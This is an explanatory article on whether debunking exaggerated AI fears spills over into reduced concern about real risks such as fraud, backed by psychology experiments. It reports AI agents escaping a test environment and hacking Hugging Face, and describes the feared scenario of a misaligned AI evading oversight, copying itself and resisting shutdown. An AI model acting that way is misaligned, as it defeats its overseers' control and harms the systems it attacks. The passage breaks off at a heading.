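# Does debunking exaggerated AI fears also reduce concern about real risks?

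## What does it mean for a debunking to spill over?

To debunk a claim is to show publicly that it is false or overstated. Doctors, engineers and journalists have long debunked alarming claims about vaccines, nuclear power and food, and they now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The claims about AI concern dangers ranging from fraud, which criminals already commit with AI, to human extinction. Someone who learns that one of these claims is wrong may stop believing only that claim. Or they may decide that people who warn about AI tend to exaggerate, and worry less about dangers that the debunker never mentioned or even considers serious. Spillover is a change in belief about a claim that the correction did not address.

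### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and posted a warning on X. Coxon, who had spent about three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

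The post got over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She suggested that it spread partly because of an incident that July, when AI agents from OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. She also complained that Coxon had offered no proof and no examples that the public or a regulator could act on.

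Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI companies, responded on September 10 with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026). He told Cooper, who had interviewed Coxon, and everybody else not to worry about extinction by 2030. He says in the subtitle that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. Marcus defends Coxon against false stories about his career. He also accepts Coxon's testimony about what people inside the two companies think, and finds it terrifying that they carry on regardless. But he rejects the inference that a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every last person, because he thinks nobody from that camp has worked out that step with any care.

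Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, quotes another post in which Marcus says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but calls Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible. By early October, Marcus was warning on Fox Business that AI will cost human lives and that self-regulation by the companies is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Anyone who read all of this would see that Marcus doesn't think AI is safe, but many people read only headlines.

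Others joined in over the following weeks. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, dismissed the extinction scenarios as fantasy but also called for urgent laws to address fraud, deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he complained that the subject crowds out others, such as what AI will do to jobs. On September 14, President Donald Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

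### Corrections and reassurances

Marcus, Ball and Trump all told the public that some fear of AI was overblown, but they were doing different things. A speaker can make a specific correction, explaining why one named claim is wrong, or offer a broad reassurance that a whole class of dangers is small or unreal.

Trump's post is a clear example of broad reassurance. The phrase "all other things bad" covers fraud and cyberattacks as well as extinction, and he reassured readers that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay with a much narrower warning. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People can worry about that without believing in human extinction, but the word "hoax" covers it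 too.

The best example of a specific correction from those weeks concerns the Hugging Face hack. Many news reports had said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had run the test with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check both statements. Mitchell also said that the model was never out of control, since the operators could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. That claim is more a matter of judgement, because a system that its operators could stop but are not watching is arguably out of control in the sense most people care about.

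Most debunkings mix rebuttals of specific claims with broader reassurance or dismissal. The title of Marcus's article names one claim and one date, but its subtitle dismisses a whole class of claims as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Ball gives a broad reassurance about extinction but warns about nearly everything else. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them as the dominant firms. This charge looks specific, but it gives anyone it persuades a reason to discount every warning from those companies, including warnings about cyberattacks, without having learned whether a particular warning is true. Marshall noticed left-leaning critics of AI making this charge by reflex, and thought it came too easily to them.

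The kind of claim the debunker attacks also matters. Some claims are factual errors that can be refuted with existing evidence. Marcus, for example, could refute rumours that Coxon had been an entry-level employee by pointing to Coxon's more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A forecast about whether humanity will survive the decade cannot be checked against the outcome until January 2031. Until then, a critic can attack the reasoning behind the forecast but cannot show that it has failed.

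A debunking can also easily drop a forecast's hedges. Marcus's title denies that AI *is going to* kill everyone by 2030, whereas Coxon had written that it *could*. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036 and is compatible with an almost 90% chance that humanity survives. So if humanity is alive and well in 2031, as Marcus expects, that won't show that Hubinger's estimate was unreasonable. A reader who remembers only that "the claim about AI killing us was debunked" has forgotten these differences in wording, date and probability.

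A verdict on a whole class of fears is even harder to assess, because it covers many claims and some of them may be true. Trump's "hoax" label would be wrong if even one of the "other things bad" turned out to be real, and several already have.

### What can happen to the other beliefs

Suppose a reader rates her worry about two claims from 0 to 10. One is that AI will kill everyone by 2030. The other is that criminals will use AI to defraud people like her. She then reads a correction of the extinction claim, and it convinces her. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the possible outcomes differ.

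| | Extinction by 2030 | AI fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 6 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if only the target belief falls | 2 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if all concern falls | 2 | 5 |
| Afterwards, if concern moves to other risks | 2 | 9 |

If her worry about fraud stays at 8, the correction has worked as intended, without spillover. A fall to 5 is the spillover people fear when they ask experts to limit their debunking. A rise to 9 is also spillover, in the opposite direction, and seems to be roughly what Ball wants. Mitchell's correction could have this effect by itself. She concluded that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place", which gives a reader who stops fearing a rogue machine a reason to worry about a careless company instead.

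Readers can also react differently to the same article. If half of them lose three points of worry about fraud and the other half gain three, the average stays the same, and researchers who looked only at averages would report no spillover.

A debunking can sometimes give readers good reason to doubt a related claim too. A third claim, that AI will kill everyone by 2060, is an example. Marcus's point that today's machines are not superintelligent is a reason to doubt the 2030 claim, but it gives little reason to doubt the 2060 claim, since he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. His point that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone applies to both dates, so a reader who accepts it should find both claims less likely. Neither point is relevant to fraud, so if reading Marcus makes someone worry less about fraud, his argument does not support that change,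 and this is the kind of spillover that would be worth preventing.

### Which fears are exaggerated?

An exaggerated fear is a claim that a danger is larger, sooner or more certain than the evidence supports. A well-founded concern is a claim about a danger that the available evidence supports, with its uncertainty stated. A concern about an improbable danger can still be well-founded, as long as whoever raises it says how improbable the danger is. Experts disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which AI fears are exaggerated and which are well-founded. They disagree most sharply about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

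People who take existential risk seriously base their argument on where the technology is heading. AI systems are improving faster than their makers expected and may soon help to build their own successors. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes the resulting fear that a system whose goals differ from people's could evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown, perhaps before anyone understood what it was.

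Sceptics think this leaves the hard part unexplained. Marcus sees no convincing way for a clever machine to lead to everybody's death, and doubts that AI researchers know much about war or the world outside their field. Ball says that Hubinger's 10% seems to have no basis. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that a bigger problem than the numbers is that the AI industry has been allowed to decide how everyone else frames the question.

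Scribner collected several estimates of the chance of doom, and they vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%, while Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". These people also define doom differently, since some count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

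The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. It noted that experts' views vary widely on whether later systems might, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The debate is also heated. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", and he evidently sees himself as correcting an exaggerated fear without dismissing safety. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable".

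### Concerns that both sides accept

Researchers can study spillover without first settling whether extinction by AI is a serious possibility. If it is, a debunking that persuades people otherwise does harm, but the harm comes from changing the belief it targeted. Spillover concerns people's other beliefs, and the dispute over extinction has no bearing on some of those.

The Hugging Face hack is one such case. Amodei cites it as a reason to slow AI development down, and Mitchell cites it as evidence of poor security at OpenAI, but both think something went wrong that should not happen again. If readers concluded from Mitchell's correction that AI companies contain their systems well enough, they would have given up a concern that she holds herself. The same is true of many immediate risks, the harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as fraud, bias, job loss and cyberattacks. Marcus,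 Ball and Mollick all insist on some of these, and Coxon and Hubinger don't deny them in their warnings.

Surveys of experts offer a longer list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated 24 risks. According to a summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if business went on as usual.

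That figure measures something different from Hubinger's number, though the two sound alike. Catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. A cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so an expert could give these answers and still think extinction very unlikely. The percentages are also judgements, and a sceptic could call them guesses, as Hinton does with his own. They have a more modest use in the study of spillover, which is to give researchers a set of dangers to ask about that could be real even if AI poses no risk of human extinction.

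The events of September 2026 cannot show how much spillover there was, because the public heard Coxon's warning, Marcus's rebuttal, Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" remark within a single week, soon after the Hugging Face hack. If a poll taken afterwards had found people less worried about AI fraud, any of these might have been the cause, or none of them. To isolate the effect of a correction, a researcher has to randomly assign people to see it or not, then ask both groups about dangers it did not address.

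## Why would correcting one fear change belief in another?

An experiment like that can show whether a correction changed other beliefs, but which beliefs the researcher should ask about, and when, depends on why spillover would happen. There are four main explanations. After a correction, a listener may trust the people who warn about AI less, feel better about AI in general, find it easier to argue against later warnings, or have more capacity to worry about other things. The last of these would increase her concern about dangers the debunker never mentioned, while the other three would usually reduce it.

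### Trust in the people who warn

Few people can check a claim about AI for themselves, so most judge it by who is making it. A warning that turns out to be false is evidence about the reliability of the person who gave it, so listeners may trust that person's other warnings less.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the people who warn about AI are reliable. A reliable warner's claims are true 80% of the time, and an unreliable one's 20% of the time. The listener has heard two warnings from these people, about two different dangers. Before she learns anything more, the chance that the second warning is true is

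0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, or 56%.

Then the first warning proves false. Reliable people would have given a false warning 20% of the time, and unreliable people 80% of the time. The chance that the warners are reliable is now

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27, or 27%.

Putting 0.27 in place of 0.6 in the first line gives the new chance that the second warning is true:

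0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%.

Her belief in the second warning has dropped by 20 percentage points, although nobody has mentioned it. Given her starting assumptions, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires this drop. But if the second warning comes from a source whose reliability is independent of the first group's, her belief in it should stay at 56%.

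So some spillover is reasonable, and how much depends on who the listener thinks is making each claim. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction and Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents both come from Anthropic, so someone who decides the estimate is nonsense has some reason to doubt the warning too. She has no such reason to doubt her bank when it warns her about AI fraud. If she groups them all as "the people who warn about AI", she will doubt the bank anyway, and her mistake will be in the grouping even though her arithmetic may be correct. If she thinks the second warning is equally likely to come from the discredited group or from an independent source, her belief in it should fall only part of the way, to 46%.

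The size of the drop also depends on the listener's initial trust. If she starts out 95% sure that the warners are reliable, she should lower her belief in the second warning only from 77% to 70%. If she thought them unreliable all along, she has little trust to lose. Belief drops most among people who are unsure whether the warners are reliable, which probably describes much of the public on AI.

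The calculation also assumes that the first warning was plainly false, but a forecast such as Hubinger's cannot be proved false so clearly. Suppose that disasters happen 10% of the time when reliable forecasters give them a 10% chance, but only 1% of the time when unreliable forecasters do. If no disaster happens, the listener's trust should fall from 60% to 58%, because reliable forecasters also thought a disaster was unlikely.

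Attacking the motives of the people giving the warnings can reduce belief more than that. If a listener hears that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit and lowers her estimate of their reliability from 60% to 30%, her belief in any one of their warnings falls to 38%, nearly as low as after a claim is proven false.

A researcher could test this explanation by telling some participants that one organisation issued both warnings and telling others that the second came from a different organisation. If belief in the second warning fell equally in both groups, distrust of a shared source could not be the reason. Trust should also rise when a warning proves true. If the first warning had proved true, the listener's trust would have risen to 86% and her belief in the second warning to 71%. People who lose trust whenever a warning proves false but gain none when one proves true are not following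 this calculation.

If a fact-checker corrects one claim and passes over another, listeners may assume that the fact-checker also checked the other and found nothing wrong with it. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. It would increase concern about the danger described in the uncorrected claim.

### One feeling about a whole technology

People often judge a danger without thinking about sources. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges something by her overall good or bad feeling about it, instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If she likes solar power, she will tend to think it is both safe and useful.

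Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used this idea to explain a puzzling pattern in surveys, where the riskier people think a technology is, the less benefit they usually see in it. They argued that risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world, because people seldom put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

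If a quick feeling causes this pattern, the pattern should be stronger when people have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating. The correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The difference was only borderline statistically significant. If it is real, people who skim headlines should be more prone to this spillover than people who read the article.

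Their other experiment comes closer to a debunking. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated everything again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as either high or low. In the low-risk text on nuclear power, students read that the industry had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant, and that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained nothing about benefits.

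Many students did not react this way. Across the texts and technologies, the rating a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got mostly the same results. People who read that the risks of a technology were low raised their rating of its benefits by about 0.7 points on average, and people who read that the risks were high lowered it by about one point. But reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier, which it should have done if one feeling drives both judgments. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about benefits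 may provoke weaker feelings than news about risks. They also note that neither experiment shows that feelings caused the changes. People may have reasoned their way from one rating to the other, or taken "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

A bigger gap is that neither experiment tested whether learning that one risk of nuclear power is small makes people less afraid of another. Both tested whether information about risk changes judgments of benefit, or the reverse. It would be surprising if a general feeling affected judgments of benefit but not of other risks, but these experiments can't rule that out. The low-risk text was also a broad reassurance about a whole technology, and correcting one specific claim might change the overall feeling much less.

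The affect heuristic predicts that if debunking makes people feel better about AI, they will worry less about all its dangers, whoever warned of them, and see its benefits as larger. A police warning about AI fraud is a useful test because distrusting AI researchers is no reason to doubt the police, but feeling better about AI could still make the warning less effective.

A correction can also make people feel worse about AI, as Mitchell's might if it makes them angry at OpenAI. The heuristic then predicts more worry about fraud and job loss. To test this, researchers have to measure how people feel about AI as well as how much they worry. If readers liked AI more after a correction but worried no less about its other dangers, that would count against this explanation.

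### Practice at arguing back

Readers of a debunking also learn how to argue. After seeing an expert take apart a bad argument, they may remember the reply and reuse it against a better one.

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory around 1960 by analogy with vaccines. Just as a weakened virus prepares the body to fight the real one, a weak argument against something a person believes, presented with its refutation, should prepare her to resist stronger arguments later. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) explains that researchers think the weak argument makes the person realise her belief is open to attack, which motivates her to defend it, and the refutation shows her how. Many inoculation messages also warn people explicitly that others will try to change their minds. A debunker who says that alarmists are out to scare the public gives much the same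 warning.

Spillover depends on whether the resistance extends to arguments that nobody has refuted. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose health advice that hardly any of them questioned, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale.

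| What the students read | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| A strong attack on the advice | 9.94 |
| A refutation of the attack's arguments, then the attack | 12.16 |
| A refutation of different arguments, then the attack | 9.96 |

McGuire had students read an attack on their belief immediately after a refutation. Refuting the arguments used in the attack protected the belief almost completely, but refuting other arguments did nothing. In two earlier studies, the attack came two days or a week later, and refuting some arguments did protect people against others. Debunking a bad argument about AI might therefore harden people against a good one they meet later. McGuire suspected that people need time to think of ways to defend a belief they have never had to defend before.

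Later research mostly supports the wider kind of protection. *A Meta-analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined 54 cases and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had received no treatment. Refuting arguments other than those used in the attack protected people about as well as refuting the same ones. The meta-analysis does not include McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, *Sixty Years Later*, 2023), so his failure to find wider protection did not lower the average.

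Fransen and colleagues also repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, with 679 students in the Netherlands who were exposed to the attack two to seven days after the treatment. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among the inoculated students and by 2.22 points among those who had read nothing beforehand. For one of the two beliefs, about the value of antibiotics, the difference between these groups was not statistically significant. The replication supports the basic effect, but it did not compare refuted arguments with new ones, so the evidence on that comparison still comes mainly from the meta-analysis.

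The finding is a problem for debunkers when the weak argument they refute is a poor version of a sound warning. Suppose a rumour spreads that criminals can empty any bank account by using AI to copy a single word of the owner's voice. An expert correctly explains that banks have other checks. A week later, a bank warns its customers that criminals are using AI to imitate relatives who urgently need money. This scam can work without fooling the bank's checks, because the customer makes the payment herself. But a customer who remembers the expert's reply may think it also answers the bank's warning, and so become easier to rob even though everything the expert said was true.

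How far a person's resistance to later warnings spreads depends on which belief she thinks she is defending. If she believes only that nobody can empty her account with one word, a bank's warning about another AI scam doesn't contradict that. If she concluded that AI scams are hype, every later warning about one contradicts her belief, and she will resist it. The same applies to extinction risk. A reader who has seen a critic mock the idea that chatbots will come to hate people may use the same reply against the argument that a system with the wrong goals could resist shutdown. That argument may fail for other reasons, but this reply doesn't refute it, because the argument doesn't require hatred.

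Inoculation can also increase distrust of the people who give warnings. Compton lists one side effect as source derogation, in which people think less of whoever attacks their belief.

These results may not carry over neatly to AI. McGuire deliberately chose beliefs that people had never heard questioned, and he cautioned that his findings might not hold for controversial ones. Hardly anyone can think the safety of AI is beyond question. Inoculation also protects only a belief that someone already holds. Debunking defends the belief of someone who already thinks AI is mostly harmless, but it challenges the belief of someone who is worried. The worried person may change her mind or learn to defend her worry better.

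Debunking could inoculate readers against later warnings without immediately reducing their concern. In McGuire's experiment, students who read a refutation but no attack agreed with the advice no more strongly than students who had read nothing. Their average was lower, at 11.30. The benefit appeared only when someone challenged the belief. A survey taken just after a debunking could therefore find no change in worry about AI fraud, even if readers had become harder to warn. To test for this, a researcher would have to give people a sound warning some days later. If the warning persuaded those who had read the debunking as much as those who had not, the debunking had not inoculated them.

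### More worry to spare

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction, as Ball does, assume that concern is limited, so people who worry less about the end of the world will worry more about fraud or their jobs. Psychologists call a version of this idea the finite pool of worry. It holds that people worry less about other threats as they worry more about one, because their emotional capacity for worry is limited. If this also works in reverse, debunking an exaggerated fear would leave people more capacity to worry about well-founded ones.

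The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test the idea, because a large new worry arrived almost everywhere at once. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in cities in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change, but they did not become less worried about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is. In an earlier poster, Sisco (2020) went further and concluded that "worry begets worry".

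A British study supports the same conclusion. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19, even in the first months of the pandemic. Climate change did become a less common topic in the about 124 million UK tweets the team also studied, but an article in The Psychologist points out that people can be concerned about something without tweeting about it.

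The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from Twitter. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that from 2019 to 2021, people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. A limit on attention would explain this as well as a limit on worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) offers better support because it measured the emotions in the tweets. During surges of COVID-19, tweets about climate change contained fewer expressions of fear and anxiety, even after the researchers allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

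Even so, counting emotional words with software cannot show whether individuals became less afraid or whether the most frightened people had started tweeting about the virus instead. Surveys that ask people directly about their worries are a better measure, and the surveys found little or no crowding out. The idea that attention is limited has much more support than the idea that worry is.

If only attention is limited, correcting a fear of extinction could free up space in newspapers and conversations for fraud and job loss, but it would not necessarily make anyone more worried about them. It may not free up much space, at least at first, because a public debunking adds to the discussion of extinction, as Marcus's rebuttal of Coxon did. And if worry about one risk increases worry about others, calming one fear could calm others too.

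All these studies also tested the effect of adding a new worry. None tested the effect of an expert removing an old one, which may not be the opposite. A direct test would give people a correction that lowers their worry about extinction, then ask how much they worry about fraud and about threats unrelated to AI, such as climate change or losing their savings. If people have a limited pool of worry, some of those worries should rise. If none does, there is little basis for hoping that debunking will redirect worry.

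A correction could also have several of these effects on the same person. It might free some of her attention for AI fraud but also make her trust warnings about it less, so her rating of the danger might not change. To detect this, researchers would need to ask how much she thinks about fraud and whom she trusts to warn her, as well as how much she worries.

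## Do corrections of false claims make people doubt true ones?

Researchers who study false news have run many experiments that test whether corrections make people more doubtful in general, and which corrections have this effect. They show some people a fact-check or a warning, then ask everyone to rate a mixture of claims, including true ones. Most of the claims are about politics, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

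### Better judgement or more doubt

If an experiment asks only about false claims, researchers can mistake doubt for good judgement, because someone who rejects everything she reads will reject every false claim. Suppose people accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones before reading some fact-checks, and 55% and 25% afterwards. The fact-checks look successful if we count only the false claims, but acceptance of true claims also falls by 15 percentage points, so the gap between the two acceptance rates stays at 30 points. This gap is the simplest measure of discernment, which is how well a person tells true claims from false ones.

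Signal detection theory gives a more exact answer. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it also applies to a radar operator deciding whether a blip is a plane or static. The theory assumes that a person finds each claim more or less plausible and accepts those above some cut-off. Her sensitivity, written d′, is how much more plausible she finds true claims than false ones on average. Her criterion, c, measures response bias, which is her general readiness to accept or reject claims whether they are true or false. It is positive if she leans towards rejecting claims and negative if she leans towards accepting them.

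d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.524. Before the fact-checks, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14. The same steps give the figures for after the fact-checks.

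| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 70% | 55% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | 0.27 |

Sensitivity barely moves, while the criterion shifts from slightly trusting to clearly doubtful. These people have become more sceptical and no better at judging.

The simple gap would have led to the same conclusion here, but it can mislead when the shift is large. If these people became so doubtful that their criterion rose to 1 while their sensitivity stayed at 0.78, they would accept 27% of true claims and 8% of false ones. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 19, even though they could still tell true from false equally well.

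Whether extra doubt does harm depends on how many of the claims people see are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, the people in the example judge 69 correctly before the fact-checks and only 57 afterwards. If 10 are true, they improve from 61 to 73. If half are true, they judge 65 correctly both before and after.

For news, the first case is much closer to reality, since false stories make up a small part of what most people read. Nobody has a comparable figure for warnings about AI, and people who disagree about extinction would disagree about which warnings to count as false. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Someone who ignores a true warning about a scam can lose her savings, while someone who believes a false one may only worry needlessly.

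### Tags on single claims and general warnings

In December 2016, Facebook began to put "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. A few months later it also showed users general tips for spotting false news. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 2,994 Americans. Most of them saw nine political headlines, six false and three true, and rated the accuracy of each on a four-point scale. For some, four of the false headlines had a tag that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named two fact-checking organisations. Some also read a general warning, modelled on Facebook's tips, before seeing the headlines.

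The tags reduced belief in the false headlines they were attached to. Without a tag, 29% of people thought a false headline was accurate, compared with 19% for "Disputed" and 16% for "Rated false". Ratings of untagged headlines, true or false, did not measurably change. The general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by only 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. These two drops did not differ significantly, so people seem to have become slightly more doubtful about headlines in general.

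A tag is a very short specific correction that identifies a false claim without explaining why it is false. A general warning, such as "Much of what you hear about AI is hype," alerts people to false claims without identifying them, so those who believe it have to decide what to discount. A broad reassurance tells people to discount everything they hear about AI.

People who saw "Rated false" tags as well as the general warning did not lose belief in the true headlines. Perhaps the tags showed them which claims were false, giving them less reason to suspect the rest. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this result, and the "Disputed" tags had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If the result holds up, a speaker who says AI hype is common could limit doubt about true claims by naming the exaggerated ones.

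*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) found a similar contrast with longer texts. In January 2022, 1,305 Americans each read one of several articles, then rated the credibility of four accurate news headlines from 0 to 100. Those who read that misinformation was everywhere gave the headlines lower ratings than those who read about the restoration of a painting. A third group read a false article followed by a fact-check, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the painting group. Reading the false article without the fact-check did lower trust in the accurate headlines.

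### Evidence from three countries

Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They ran the same experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with 6,127 people in total. There were six kinds of mock Facebook post, and each participant outside the control group saw two posts of one kind. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale. The American results, compared with the control group, were as follows:

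| What the posts contained | Belief in false claims | Scepticism about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-checks that stressed the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | +0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
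| News about misinformation, with a note that it is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 |

The increases in scepticism are small, between about a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation. The last row is surprising because readers became more sceptical of true claims even after seeing news that misinformation was a smaller problem than many people feared. Any mention of misinformation may have been enough to make them wary.

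In the United States, only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. They reduced belief in false claims at least three times as much as they increased scepticism about true ones. In Poland, none of the posts improved discernment, and news about misinformation without the reassuring note made it worse. Four of the six kinds of post made Poles more sceptical of true claims, by 0.13 to 0.16 points. In Hong Kong, the effects were in similar directions but mostly too weak to be statistically significant. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong participants, few of whom were over 55, may have had more experience with misinformation and corrections. The results therefore don't fully support the abstract's claim that all the interventions reduced belief in false information.

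Fact-checks that stressed the claim instead of the person seemed to cause less doubt about true information in the United States but more in Poland, and the difference was not significant in either country. Over a third of participants failed a question about what they had just read, so many may not have noticed how the two versions differed.

The results for fact-checks conflict with those of Clayton and colleagues, whose estimates are precise enough to rule out a 0.1-point drop in belief in true headlines after "Rated false" tags. Hoes and colleagues found effects of about that size. One possible reason for the conflict is that a tag sits directly under the false headline while the other headlines have none, so readers can easily see which claim it applies to. People who read two fact-checks and then rate unrelated statements have no such contrast. Viewers who see an expert debunk a claim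 about AI on television are in the same position as the fact-check readers, because the well-founded warnings appear somewhere else.

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the lower belief in false claims. Seeing two Facebook posts evidently does not cause lasting doubt. But someone who follows AI news may see a new debunking every few days, and this experiment cannot show whether doubt builds up with repeated corrections.

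### Warnings that are wrong or vague

Debunkers can also be mistaken, or so vague that readers can't tell which part of a story the debunker is rejecting. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have found that people told that an account contains errors also reject some of its accurate details, a result known as the tainted truth effect.

In 2017, researchers tested the effect on political news. They showed 434 Americans a four-minute video of speeches in Congress, then gave them a news article about the speeches. Some people then saw a warning that some information in the article was inaccurate. For one group this warning was false, because every detail in their article matched the video. Everyone then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the video.

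On nine of the questions, the false warning reduced correct answers by about 8 percentage points among people with the accurate article. On the other eleven, the drop was about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. People who saw the warning still remembered more than those whose article contained no specific facts (roughly 69% versus 59%), so the warning removed only part of the article's benefit. But they found the article less credible and were about twice as likely to say that none of the offered answers was right.

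When the article did contain errors, people given the same warning picked its false details in 25% of cases instead of 33%. Their memory for its accurate details was about 4 points lower, although this difference could have been due to chance.

These results fit the explanation based on trust. Someone who hears only that Coxon's post was overblown may likewise reject its testimony about the AI companies, which Marcus accepted.

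### False claims that nobody corrects

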